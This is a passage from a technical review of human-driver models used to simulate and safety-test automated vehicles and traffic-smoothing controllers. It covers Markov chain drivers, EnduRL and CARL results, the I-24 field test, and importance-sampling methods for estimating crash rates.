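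The mean was 0.211 for the recorded human pairs and 0.207 for the Markov chain model's trajectories. The difference was not significant (p = 0.199), nor was it when one of the two vehicles was automated. But the S-curve equation also passed all three tests, with a mean of 0.213 for human pairs (p = 0.144). That equation always responds to the same situation in the same way, so the test evidently can't detect a complete lack of randomness.

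A non-significant result means only that the test found no difference, and its chance of finding one depends on the sample size. Two other equations passed with the 420 and 544 test cases that involved automated vehicles but failed with the 3,276 human pairs. If the Markov chain model's small difference had persisted in three times as many human pairs, the p-value would have been about 0.03 and the model would have failed too.

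The transition probabilities also come from the same table that generates the model's behaviour, which biases the measure in the model's favour. Because each trajectory is reduced to a single average, a drive with one very unrealistic moment can have the same geometric mean as an ordinary drive.

### Drivers who would not close the gap

In the tests so far, the leader followed a recorded path. Chung and colleagues next put 200 simulated human drivers on a 3,000 m ring road for five minutes, so that they all responded to one another. The cars started at 5.84 m/s, the steady speed of the fitted IDM. In one experiment, a single car slowed for a while and then sped up again.

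In the original model, the car in front pulled away after the disturbance had passed, and the followers travelled on in a bunch without closing the large gap. The table had no entries for gaps over 45 m, so the program used the nearest cluster. The recorded drivers in that cluster were following someone 45 m ahead, and many of them presumably had no reason to speed up. An IDM driver would have accelerated towards the desired speed, but the Markov chain model has no desired speed, so it depends on recordings of people driving freely.

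Chung and colleagues therefore added recordings of cars that had no leader or were more than 45 m behind one. The table needs a gap and a closing speed for every reading, so they gave each of these cars an imaginary "ghost" leader 45 m ahead, travelling at the same speed. To avoid including cars that were slowing down for traffic lights, stop signs or pedestrian crossings, they took this data only from places without them, about a tenth of the Waymo scenes. With the new data, the simulated drivers accelerated, closed the gap and returned to steady traffic.

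The ghost leader works well for an empty road but can misrepresent a distant queue. Suppose a driver travelling at 15 m/s is 60 m behind a stationary car and has already started to brake. The real leader is too far away to count, so the table records the driver as braking behind a car that is keeping a steady distance. A simulated driver on an open road may later draw that acceleration and slow down for no reason. The table would also lack an example of early braking for a queue, which matters when an automated vehicle is waiting at the end of one.

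The motorway version of the model also uses recordings from Interstate 294, from the TGSIM dataset, and extends the table to gaps of 150 m and speeds of 40 m/s. Its ghost leader is 150 m ahead.

### Crashes on the ring and the safety filter

Free-driving data reduced crashes in steady traffic but didn't eliminate them. Chung and colleagues then added a safety filter based on TTC. If TTC is under 3 s, the driver can draw only from the lowest 5% of accelerations in the cluster, normally the hardest braking. Between 3 and 10 s, the driver draws from the lowest 30%. The table gives the average number of crashes per run over 20 runs. The last column is from a separate experiment with 40 cars starting at 30 m/s.

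| Model | Steady traffic | Mild disturbance | Severe disturbance | High-speed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, with or without noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Original Markov chain | 12.05 | 15.90 | 37.05 | 7.40 |
| + free-driving data | 1.90 | 6.00 | 30.75 | 11.10 |
| + safety filter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.05 | 3.20 |
| + motorway data | 0.25 | 0.00 | 9.35 | 0.70 |

In the "severe" disturbance, one car brakes at 1 m/s², which brings it from 5.84 m/s to rest in about six seconds, and then stands still for roughly half a minute. This is not an emergency stop, and human drivers routinely handle similar stops at red lights, yet the original model had 37 crashes.

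At the starting speed, 200 cars cover a total of about 350 km in five minutes. Twelve crashes in steady traffic is therefore one every 29 km, a rate thousands of times higher than that of real drivers. The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because twenty runs without a crash cover only 7,000 km. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that the model crashes less than once every 2,300 km or so.

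Chung and colleagues have a good reason to want a filter, because drivers often accelerate towards the car in front just before changing lanes, and in a single-lane simulation the same acceleration causes a collision. They had already cut two seconds from each end of every recording to reduce this problem. But the filter removes every weak response to danger, including those of drivers who were distracted or misjudged the closing speed, and a safety test needs some of these drivers.

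In a cluster of 23 readings, the lowest 5% is about one reading. A simulated driver with a TTC under 3 s therefore responds at every step with roughly the hardest braking recorded in that cluster. If an automated vehicle brakes suddenly for a shadow, the filtered driver behind it starts braking hard as soon as TTC drops below the threshold, so the simulation would make the vehicle's mistake look less dangerous than it is on a real road.

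The filter affects ordinary driving too. A driver closing at 5 m/s on a slower car 30 m ahead has a TTC of 6 s, so the model can sample only the lowest 30% of accelerations. Chung and colleagues point out that every acceleration still comes from real data. However, the TTC thresholds and percentages that limit which accelerations the model can use do not come from that data. In critical situations, the model therefore relies on a hand-written safety rule, much as the IDM does.

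Removing recordings in which the follower soon changed lanes would address the cause more directly. It would keep the late and weak reactions of drivers who stayed in their lane, though some data would be lost. A tester could also run the model with and without the filter to see how much the result depends on it, but the unfiltered version crashes too often on its own for its collisions to be useful.

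The filter can't prevent all crashes because it can only select braking that the table contains. If nobody in a cluster braked hard enough, or if the outlier rule removed those who did, even the strongest braking available is too weak. In severe disturbances, the version with motorway data crashed slightly more often than the one without, though with 20 runs each the difference could be due to chance. The motorway data clearly helped at high speed.

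### The comparison with the Nagoya Dome

In steady traffic on the simulated ring, the IDM cars all kept the same speed, with or without added noise, while the Markov chain drivers' speeds fluctuated. Real drivers' speeds also fluctuated in the experiment at the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium, and Chung and colleagues concluded that their model reproduces real traffic better.

They are right that real traffic is never perfectly uniform, but they made the comparison by eye and give no figures for the size or duration of the fluctuations. With more noise, the noisy IDM would also have produced visible fluctuations. The 20-car session they chose is one of those that Tadaki and colleagues excluded because the drivers were cautious.

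The density was also too low for a demanding test. Twenty cars on a 314 m circle give 0.064 cars per metre, and 200 cars on 3,000 m give 0.067. Jams formed in the Nagoya Dome at a higher density, about 0.086 according to *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025), which simulates the same experiment with another driver model. A realistic model should produce such jams with about 270 cars on the 3,000 m ring, but Chung and colleagues didn't report a run at that density.

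The Markov chain drivers also settled at a different speed from the IDM drivers. Chung and colleagues suggest that this makes conclusions from fitted equations unreliable, since their own model predicts trajectories better. But they had no measured speed for traffic at this density, so the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

### What the Waymo data underrepresents

A model that samples recorded accelerations inherits whatever is missing from the recordings. In an earlier study, *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), who included all five of the Markov chain model's creators, compared the Waymo data with the helicopter recordings from Phoenix. They concluded that the Waymo data underrepresents short headways and sharp braking.

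Smoothing is one possible reason. Waymo's software estimates each car's position at a given moment partly from data recorded before and after that moment, which can blur the delay before a driver reacts as well as flatten sudden braking.

The clearest evidence about human drivers comes from queues at traffic lights. Zhang and colleagues measured the headway, the time between successive cars crossing the stop line, after the light turned green, and compared it with camera measurements from three American junctions published in 2005. The second car crossed 2.89 s after the first in the Waymo data and 2.31 s after it in the older study. Headways were longer in the Waymo data at all five queue positions compared, though different cities and years could explain part of the gap. Human headways in the Waymo and Phoenix data did not differ significantly (p = 0.125), but the Phoenix data included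 only 110 headways, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

For braking, Zhang and colleagues built a transition table from 775 Waymo recordings of cars slowing to a stop behind another car, and used it to calculate how probable 38 similar stops in Phoenix were. The average transition probability was 0.635 in Phoenix and 0.751 in the Waymo data, and 5 of the 38 stops were very improbable according to the Waymo table. A second test, based on the distances between pairs of trajectories, gave p < 0.0001. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test treated 29,450 distances as independent evidence, although they came from only 38 Phoenix stops.

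The braking analysis was mainly meant to check how well the dataset represents automated vehicles, so it is weaker evidence about human drivers. Zhang and colleagues also can't separate the effect of smoothing from differences in location, year and Waymo's own driving software. They still advise against using the dataset as an unquestioned standard for driver behaviour, especially in safety work. The Markov chain model depends on the dataset more heavily than a fitted equation would, because its simulated driver can't brake harder than the hardest reading left in the table after smoothing. An IDM driver fitted to the same smoothed data can still brake harder than any driver in it when the gap closes quickly.

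## Harsher simulated driving and traffic-smoothing controllers

An automated car that leaves a larger gap and brakes gently can weaken a stop-and-go wave for everyone behind it. Researchers usually develop the software that does this, called a traffic-smoothing controller, in simulations where the other drivers follow the IDM. Poudel and colleagues built EnduRL, and later CARL, partly to test whether these controllers still work when the surrounding drivers accelerate and brake more harshly.

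### The test roads and the controllers

Both papers use a single-lane ring with 22 vehicles at a density of 85 per km, so the ring is about 259 m round. Automated cars make up 5%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the vehicles (1, 4, 9 or 13 cars). EnduRL adds a bottleneck, a straight road that narrows from eight lanes to four and then to two, with 3,600 vehicles entering per hour. After the controllers have had time to settle the traffic, the program repeatedly overrides only the human drivers for six minutes, using random accelerations or, in CARL, a cloned network's output at short gaps.

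Poudel and colleagues tested these earlier controllers:

- FollowerStopper drives at a fixed target speed and drops below it when the car ahead gets too close.
- The proportional-integral (PI) controller estimates the traffic's average speed from its own past speeds and drives at roughly that speed.
- Bilateral control responds to the cars ahead and behind and tries to stay midway between them.
- Linear adaptive cruise control aims for a constant time gap to the car ahead.
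- Wu's controller, named after its lead designer Cathy Wu, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning that observes only its own car and the one ahead. In the bottleneck, another learned controller takes its place, with access to road-wide information such as traffic density.

They also trained two controllers by reinforcement learning, one for safety and one for efficiency. Both use a congestion classifier, a small network that takes the positions and speeds of the vehicles up to 50 m ahead (55 m in CARL). It predicts whether congestion will be forming, clearing or absent ten time steps later (one second on the ring). For example, the label is "forming" if the gaps get shorter from each vehicle to the next one ahead. The classifier was right 95.5% of the time on the ring and 85.2% in the bottleneck, where it could not anticipate cars merging from other lanes.

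The safety controller's reward on the ring gives little weight to speed and heavily penalises acceleration, with an extra penalty when congestion is forming. It includes neither TTC nor DRAC, so any improvement in those measures is a by-product of smooth driving.

### Results on the ring and in the bottleneck

The table shows the ring results with a single automated car. The CARL figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs, and the EnduRL figures are means over five. DRAC is in m/s² and throughput in vehicles per hour.

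| Controller | DRAC, EnduRL | DRAC, CARL | Throughput, EnduRL | Throughput, CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human-driver models only) | 1.19 | 1.62 ± 0.56 | 986 | 988 ± 10 |
| FollowerStopper | 0.80 | 0.89 ± 0.27 | 1,214 | 1,283 ± 42 |
| PI controller | 2.53 | 1.89 ± 0.88 | 1,260 | 1,343 ± 63 |
| Bilateral control | 2.87 | 2.82 ± 0.10 | 1,046 | 1,023 ± 15 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1.40 | 1.42 ± 0.03 | 1,036 | 1,031 ± 15 |
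| Wu's controller | 1.38 | 1.23 ± 0.39 | 1,060 | 1,048 ± 82 |
| Poudel and colleagues' safety controller | 0.54 | 0.36 ± 0.10 | – | – |
| Poudel and colleagues' efficiency controller | – | – | 1,272 | 1,242 ± 51 |

In EnduRL, the cars with the PI controller and bilateral control needed to brake more than twice as hard to avoid a crash as the worst-placed car in all-human traffic. EnduRL's formula doubles every value of this measure, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). By the usual definition, these cars needed about 1.3 and 1.4 m/s², compared with 0.6 m/s² for the car in all-human traffic. All of these rates are moderate and far below the tyres' limit.

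The result for bilateral control held up in CARL, where it barely varied between runs. The PI controller's excess shrank to 0.27 m/s², less than its standard error of about 0.33, so it could be due to chance. Bilateral control probably does badly because it is designed to move its own car closer to the one in front when a disturbed driver surges up from behind.

The dashes in the table matter because Poudel and colleagues combine their two controllers in a single row, taking the safety figures from one and the efficiency figures from the other. No car in either paper achieved both sets of figures. CARL's safety controller kept traffic moving at 3.31 m/s during a longer series of disturbances. The all-human throughput of 988 vehicles per hour corresponds to about 3.2 m/s, so this controller made traffic safer but hardly any faster.

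Most of the earlier controllers also performed fairly well on throughput. With one automated car, FollowerStopper and the PI controller had higher throughput in CARL than the new efficiency controller. At 60% automation, the efficiency controller reached 1,473 vehicles per hour, 49% above the all-human figure, compared with 1,448 for plain adaptive cruise control.

In the bottleneck, EnduRL's efficiency controller raised throughput from 1,652 to 2,340 vehicles per hour at 40% automation. Fuel economy fell from 15.8 to 8.7 miles per gallon, so the bottleneck "efficiency" gain of up to 41% given in the paper's introduction applies only to throughput. Poudel and colleagues note that the controller's reward doesn't include fuel. The earlier controllers changed throughput much less. It stayed between 1,594 and 1,924 vehicles per hour at all four automation shares.

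### One car against the worst of 22

Poudel and colleagues' safety comparison favours automation because it takes the worst value from different sets of cars. They report the worst value among only the automated cars when these are present, but the worst among all 22 cars when all the drivers are human. The worst of 22 cars will usually look more dangerous than a single car, even if every car drives identically.

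A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each car's DRAC is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean m. The expected worst value among n cars is then

$$m\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is m for one car and 3.7m for 22. A single automated car that drove exactly like everyone else would appear to reduce DRAC by 73%. The reductions for the safety controller at this share were 55% in EnduRL and 78% in CARL. The real bias is probably smaller than in this model, because cars on a ring pass through the same waves and their values are not independent.

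With 13 automated cars, the same calculation gives an apparent reduction of only 14%. The actual reductions were 32% in EnduRL and 65% in CARL, so counting alone is unlikely to explain them. But the 13 cars drive in a row, so only the first follows a human driver. The other 12 follow automated cars, which never surge or brake at random.

The baseline is also at a disadvantage because all 22 of its drivers receive random disturbances, while the automated cars receive none. A better comparison would replace the automated car with an undisturbed IDM car and leave the other drivers unchanged. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the controller and how much from the absence of disturbances. The results also exclude the human drivers' safety as soon as one car is automated, so a controller that increased the danger to the driver behind it would not score worse for it.

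These biases weaken the evidence for the new safety controller but strengthen the finding about bilateral control, since one undisturbed car did worse than the worst of 22 disturbed ones.

It is also unclear how severe the disturbances were in practice. A driver who starts 6.8 m behind a car at the same speed and accelerates at 3 m/s² for one second reaches a DRAC of 1.7 by EnduRL's formula. With 22 drivers disturbed about 20 times each, the highest DRAC should be well above that, yet the baseline is only 1.19. Either the simulator cut the strongest disturbances short or the reported values are some kind of average.

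Averaging TTC over ten runs can also hide unsafe runs. Poudel and colleagues emphasise that only their safety controller stays above 4 s, a common warning threshold, at every share of automated vehicles. At 40% its mean was 4.22 s with a standard deviation of 2.08 s, so some runs almost certainly fell below the threshold. Bilateral control had a slightly higher mean at that share, 4.35 s, with a standard deviation of 6.61 s. Nine runs at about 2 s, well below the threshold, and one at 24 s would produce those figures.

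### Why Wu's controller brought traffic to a crawl

In EnduRL, throughput with Wu's controller fell from 1,060 vehicles per hour at 5% automation to 654 at 20%, 338 at 40% and 280 at 60%. Throughput on a ring equals density times average speed, so 280 vehicles per hour corresponds to an average speed of 3.3 km/h, which is slower than walking, compared with 11.6 km/h without any automated cars.

The arrangement of the cars changes along with the automated share, so the rough human drivers may not be the only cause. A single automated car drives among humans, while 4, 9 or 13 form a platoon. Wu's controller had probably learned to leave a wide gap when it drove the only automated car on the ring. Thirteen cars in a row using it would each leave such a gap, and because the ring's length is fixed, the nine human drivers would be squeezed into the remaining road.

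Poudel and colleagues avoided this problem with their own platoons by training the followers separately, with a reward for staying close to the platoon's leader, but they describe no such training for Wu's controller. Running the same platoon without disturbances would show whether rough driving contributed to the collapse. CARL found a similar decline, to 456 vehicles per hour at 40% and 556 at 60%, but the runs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 240.

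Some of the other controllers also did better in platoons. Adaptive cruise control could not stabilise EnduRL's disturbed ring with one or four cars but did so with nine, and its throughput rose from 1,036 to 1,444. Without runs that spread the automated cars around the ring, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from having more of them and how much from grouping them.

### Calm and disturbed traffic compared

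Neither paper tests each controller both with and without disturbances while keeping everything else the same, so neither can show that rough driving changes how these controllers are assessed.

EnduRL reports average speeds on an undisturbed ring, but at 81 vehicles per km instead of 85. Traffic with FollowerStopper averaged 5.20 m/s on that ring and about 4.0 m/s on the denser, disturbed one. Each car has about 0.6 m less space on the denser ring, and an IDM driver with a time gap of 1 s would slow by about 0.6 m/s for that reason alone. Density could therefore account for about half of the drop.

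CARL has better evidence, from runs in which disturbances started only after 1,000 seconds and lasted half an hour. The table shows the average speed of traffic with one automated car.

| Controller | Before disturbances (m/s) | During disturbances (m/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's controller | 4.88 | 3.35 | −31% |
| Efficiency controller | 4.37 | 3.95 | −10% |
| Safety controller | 3.48 | 3.31 | −5% |

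Wu's controller was the fastest in calm traffic but lost its lead when the simulated drivers became rougher. The six-minute runs showed the same pattern, with the efficiency controller's throughput 194 vehicles per hour higher than Wu's, a difference of more than six times the standard error. A developer choosing for speed would have picked Wu's controller after testing only with ordinary IDM drivers, but the efficiency controller after testing with CARL. This is the strongest evidence in the two papers that human-driver models matter.

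It covers only the three learned controllers, however, and the comparison may have been unfair to Wu's. EnduRL's abstract says that the disturbances were part of the training, but its description of the method mentions them only in testing. If the new controllers did train with the disturbances, they had an advantage over Wu's, which presumably did not. The reversal would then show that a controller does best in the kind of traffic it trained in, which is still a reason to make training traffic realistic.

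The reversal also doesn't show which ranking would hold on a real road, because nobody has shown that CARL's traffic matches the recordings. However, swapping EnduRL's disturbances for CARL's made little difference to the five earlier controllers. With one automated car, both papers rank them in the same order on DRAC, from FollowerStopper as the safest to bilateral control as the least safe.

### The 100-car test on Interstate 24

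Two of these controllers had already worked among real drivers. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments in which one car smoothed the traffic and people drove the rest. There were 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m circular track, almost exactly the same density as on the simulated ring. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that FollowerStopper reduced the variance of speed by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%.

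Jang and colleagues also report on a much larger test. In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of American universities and partners, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the road where CARL's recordings were made. Hired drivers steered the cars, most of which were Nissans. On the Nissans, a learned controller adjusted the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control.

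The project's simulator treated human drivers very differently from CARL. The lead car in a single lane replayed a drive recorded on the same motorway. One automated car followed it, then 24 IDM drivers, and this pattern could repeat. The automated car therefore faced real human braking, directly or indirectly, but the drivers behind it were identical. Jang and colleagues describe adding random noise to these drivers' accelerations, but their parameter table sets the noise to zero.

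Waves still grew in this traffic because the team chose IDM parameters that make it unstable below 18 m/s (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They trained an earlier version of the controller on just four recorded drives, split into 50-second pieces, and tested it on six others.

The followers affect training as well as the score. The controller's reward included the fuel use of the 24 cars behind it, so it learned whatever driving saved fuel among IDM drivers. Earlier versions that counted only the automated car's own fuel did not reduce total traffic fuel use.

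Lichtlé and colleagues found simulated fuel savings of over 15% on drives with many waves when one car in 25 was automated. Adding lane changes weakened the smoothing, because other cars moved into the gaps. Jang and colleagues' mileage figures for the version that went on the road imply fuel savings of 17% to 23% in a simulated wave but only about 3% in a bottleneck.

### What the cameras measured

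On the road, the team could not observe the same morning without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues call this "the absence of a counterfactual" and say that traffic differs too much between days for a simple before-and-after comparison. The Nissans ran their standard cruise control on Monday and stayed off the road on Tuesday because of bad weather. They ran the new controller from Wednesday to Friday, but there were server faults on two of those days.

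They therefore used the I-24 MOTION cameras to compare cars at different distances behind the nearest active automated car. Speeds varied less close behind an automated car, and cars there burned less fuel per second. On Friday, they also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic, using the determinant of the covariance matrix. It was 10.2 for cars within 300 m and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 m behind.

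This is encouraging, but cars close behind an automated car were also slower on average, and a slower car burns less fuel per second even when it burns the same amount per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1 g/s at 20 m/s and one that burns 0.95 g/s at 19 m/s both use 50 g per kilometre. The automated cars also drove only in certain lanes and at certain times, so traffic near them may have differed for other reasons.

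brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post from the Berkeley team, later gave a larger figure of 15% to 20% energy savings around the controlled cars. If that estimate comes from the same comparison by distance, it has the same weaknesses. It also depends on formulas that convert speed and acceleration into fuel, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) stresses how heavily the project's results rely on the accuracy of these formulas.

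Switching the controllers on and off at random times would have shown their effect much more clearly. Longer recordings could at least show how much traffic varies between ordinary mornings. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of rush-hour traffic recorded on the same stretch in 2024.

None of these road measurements tests EnduRL's warning about safety. Jang and colleagues report speeds, accelerations and fuel use, but not TTC or DRAC, and the Nissans relied on their factory cruise control to keep a safe distance.

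*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed road result, from one Toyota with a different controller. As the Toyota drove through a wave, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 m ahead of it in its lane and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 m behind, a drop of 52%. The result covers a single wave on a single run, but the wave passed undamped through a nearby comparison lane without the Toyota, which offers some support.

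Oscillations reappeared about 600 m behind the Toyota, and when Hayat and colleagues included cars up to 1,400 m behind, the variance was 5% higher than in front. IDM drivers without noise would probably have stayed smooth for longer, because they only pass on disturbances, whereas the Hefei experiment suggested that real drivers also start them. A simulator with noise-free followers is therefore likely to overestimate how many cars benefit from each automated one, and to underestimate how many automated cars a motorway needs.

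## Estimating crash rates from simulated traffic

Poudel and colleagues judged safety by TTC and DRAC, which measure how close cars came to crashing. A crash rate is easier to interpret, because testers can compare it with the rate for human drivers. Testers can estimate one by counting crashes over many simulated miles, but the result depends heavily on the simulated drivers' rarest behaviour.

### Why rare behaviour matters so much

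Suppose two human-driver models both produce accelerations with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². One draws them from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The other uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fades more slowly at the extremes. The probability of braking harder than x is

$$P_{\text{normal}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{0.5}\right), \qquad P_{\text{Laplace}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\sqrt{2}\,x/0.5},$$

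where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Braking harder than | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 m/s² | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 570 |
| 3 m/s² | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

With ten independent draws per second, the Laplace driver would brake harder than 3 m/s² about four times an hour, and the normal driver about once in three years of non-stop driving. If an automated vehicle crashes only when its leader brakes that hard, the two models give crash rates that differ by a factor of about 100,000. Yet the models have the same mean and standard deviation, and produce braking harder than 1 m/s² at similar rates.

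Differences between drivers can produce a similar excess of hard braking. Suppose 95% of drivers have normally distributed accelerations with a standard deviation of 0.43 m/s², and the other 5% are much rougher, with a standard deviation of 1.2 m/s². The overall standard deviation is still 0.5 m/s², but the probability of braking harder than 3 m/s² is about 3 in 10,000, and the rougher drivers account for almost all of that braking. A model that gives every driver the average roughness would miss nearly all of it.

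### Importance sampling

Even with a good human-driver model, most simulated miles are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by simulating dangerous behaviour more often than it really happens and then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x under the human-driver model, and let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws runs from another distribution, q(x), and weights each crash by p(x)/q(x):

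$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x I(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the leader brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated vehicle crashes in a fifth of those and never otherwise. The crash rate is 2 in 100,000. If the tester makes the leader brake hard in half of all runs, 1,000 runs will contain about 500 hard stops and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

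$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.00002,$$

which is correct. Its standard error is about 9.5%, and an ordinary simulation would need around 5.6 million runs to match that.

The weights use p(x) from the human-driver model, so the method can't correct errors in that model. If real leaders brake hard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate is 2 in 10,000, but the estimate will still converge to 2 in 100,000. More runs only narrow the margin of error around the wrong value. If the model never produces some behaviour, p(x) is zero, and crashes caused by that behaviour add nothing to the estimate, however often the tester simulates them.

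Long runs also create a practical difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. If q makes each of 100 decisions just 20% more likely than p does, the weight is 1/1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 80 million. Other runs have much larger weights, and a handful of them can dominate the estimate, so the tester has to choose carefully which behaviour to change.

### Zhao and colleagues' car-following test

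Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, applied importance sampling to an automated vehicle behind a human leader. They used 1.3 million miles of driving from Safety Pilot, the Ann Arbor project that also supplied the data for the quantile networks. From 163,332 stretches of following, each longer than 50 s, they fitted one equation for how the leader's acceleration a and speed v evolve in steps of 0.3 s:

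$$a_{k+1} = 0.034 + 0.852\,a_k - 0.0014\,v_k + u_k, \qquad u_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.395^2).$$

The leader keeps most of its current acceleration, drifts back towards about 24 m/s and receives a random disturbance u at every step. All leaders share the same parameters, so the model includes random variation in each driver's behaviour but no lasting differences between drivers.

The equation implies normally distributed accelerations with a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s². A leader would brake harder than 3 m/s² for one time step every few hours of driving, but harder than 6 m/s² only about once in 10 million years. Real drivers brake that hard far more often. Zhao and colleagues had smoothed the noisy accelerations over 16 readings, or 1.6 s, which flattens brief hard braking. The recordings also contained few emergencies. The 1.3 million miles would include two or three police-reported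 crashes at the American average that the paper quotes, one per 530,000 miles.

The automated vehicle used a simple simulated controller, not a commercial system. It started at 20 m/s and responded to the gap and the closing speed, with a target distance of 40 m behind the vehicle ahead. It could brake at up to 9.81 m/s².

To choose q, Zhao and colleagues found the most probable sequence of random pushes that would cause a crash at a given moment, then shifted the leader's average acceleration towards that sequence. They varied the target moment from run to run. In a typical crash, the leader sped up, the automated vehicle accelerated to keep up and overshot, and the leader then braked hard. When they instead made the leader more erratic by drawing its accelerations from a uniform distribution, the crash estimate had still not settled after a million runs, because crashes require a particular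 sequence of accelerations.

The table shows how many runs each method needed before the 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate. A conflict is a gap of less than 30 feet (9.1 m), and injuries range from moderate to fatal.

| Event | Ordinary runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Conflict | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

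Zhao and colleagues plotted the event rates without listing them, but the run counts give approximate values for two. An ordinary simulation needs about 41 events to reach this precision, which implies roughly one crash in 10 million runs and four conflicts in 100,000. The injury rate must be lower than the crash rate, because each crash added only its probability of causing injury, which rose with impact speed.

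The accelerated and ordinary simulations gave matching crash rates, so the weighting worked. But both used the same leader model, and the crash rate is very sensitive to that model. If the pushes are normally distributed, a probability of 1 in 10 million corresponds to a disturbance about 5.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation were 10% larger, the same disturbance would be only 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, and crashes would be about 11 times as frequent. The choice of smoothing window could easily cause a 10% error in the standard deviation.

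### Traffic matched to recordings

Researchers at the University of Michigan, where Zhao and colleagues also worked, next built more realistic traffic. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes background drivers whose behaviour follows recorded distributions. The researchers tested the same automated vehicle, controlled by the IDM and the MOBIL lane-changing rule, in 5 million runs of 400 m in this traffic and 5 million in SUMO's default traffic. It crashed 276 times in the matched traffic but never in default SUMO, whose drivers avoid collisions by design.

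Changing only the background drivers took the IDM from no crashes to about one every 4,500 miles, more than 100 times the police-reported rate for human drivers. The IDM may have handled this traffic poorly, or the traffic may have been too dangerous. One way to find out is to check how often the background drivers crash into one another.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, made that check central to their model, NeuralNDE (NDE stands for naturalistic driving environment). They built it for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, where roadside sensors track every vehicle. Every 0.4 s, a neural network takes the movements of up to 32 vehicles over the last two seconds and predicts a normal distribution for each vehicle's next position. They trained the network to imitate the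 recordings and, as in GAIL, to fool a classifier.

The network alone crashed far too often, so they added two components. When the predicted positions of two cars overlap, a "conflict critic" either accepts the crash or passes the case to a second network, which changes the cars' movements to avoid it. The critic accepts each type of crash with its own fixed probability. Yan and colleagues set these probabilities by repeatedly running the simulation and applying

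$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{recorded crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}.$$

If the critic accepts 10% of predicted crashes and the simulated crash rate is twice the recorded one, the acceptance probability is lowered to 5% for the next run. Once the overall crash rate was right, the researchers adjusted the probability for each crash type in a similar way.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in the records, and a realistic mix of rear-end, sideswipe and angle crashes. Both results follow from the tuning, although Yan and colleagues present them as evidence of realism. A model with unrealistic drivers could match the records equally well if it produced enough conflicts of each type for the critic to accept.

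Yan and colleagues' other checks are more convincing because they didn't tune the model to them. Simulated crash severity was close to that in police reports, and the distances between cars less than 10 m apart were close to those recorded at the roundabout. The model also reproduced post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. However, all these comparisons concern the roundabout that supplied the training data. They also modelled a German roundabout, but only to check normal driving.

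The tuning is also valid only for traffic in which people drive every car. Suppose an automated vehicle brakes for a shadow on the way into the roundabout, and the network predicts that the car behind will hit it. The critic accepts this crash with a probability chosen to match rear-end crashes between human drivers, and otherwise the second network prevents it. The tuning is no evidence that people would fail to stop equally often in this situation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people might drive differently around automated vehicles and that the model might therefore need further work.

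### Dense reinforcement learning

NeuralNDE makes crashes about as rare as they are on the road, so testing a vehicle in it directly would take a very long time. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) worked on speeding up testing, using different traffic models built from Safety Pilot and another Michigan recording programme. Background cars normally follow these models, but at a critical moment the program picks the car most likely to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that it will make a dangerous manoeuvre. The other cars keep driving normally, so most ratios in a run's weight stay at or near one.

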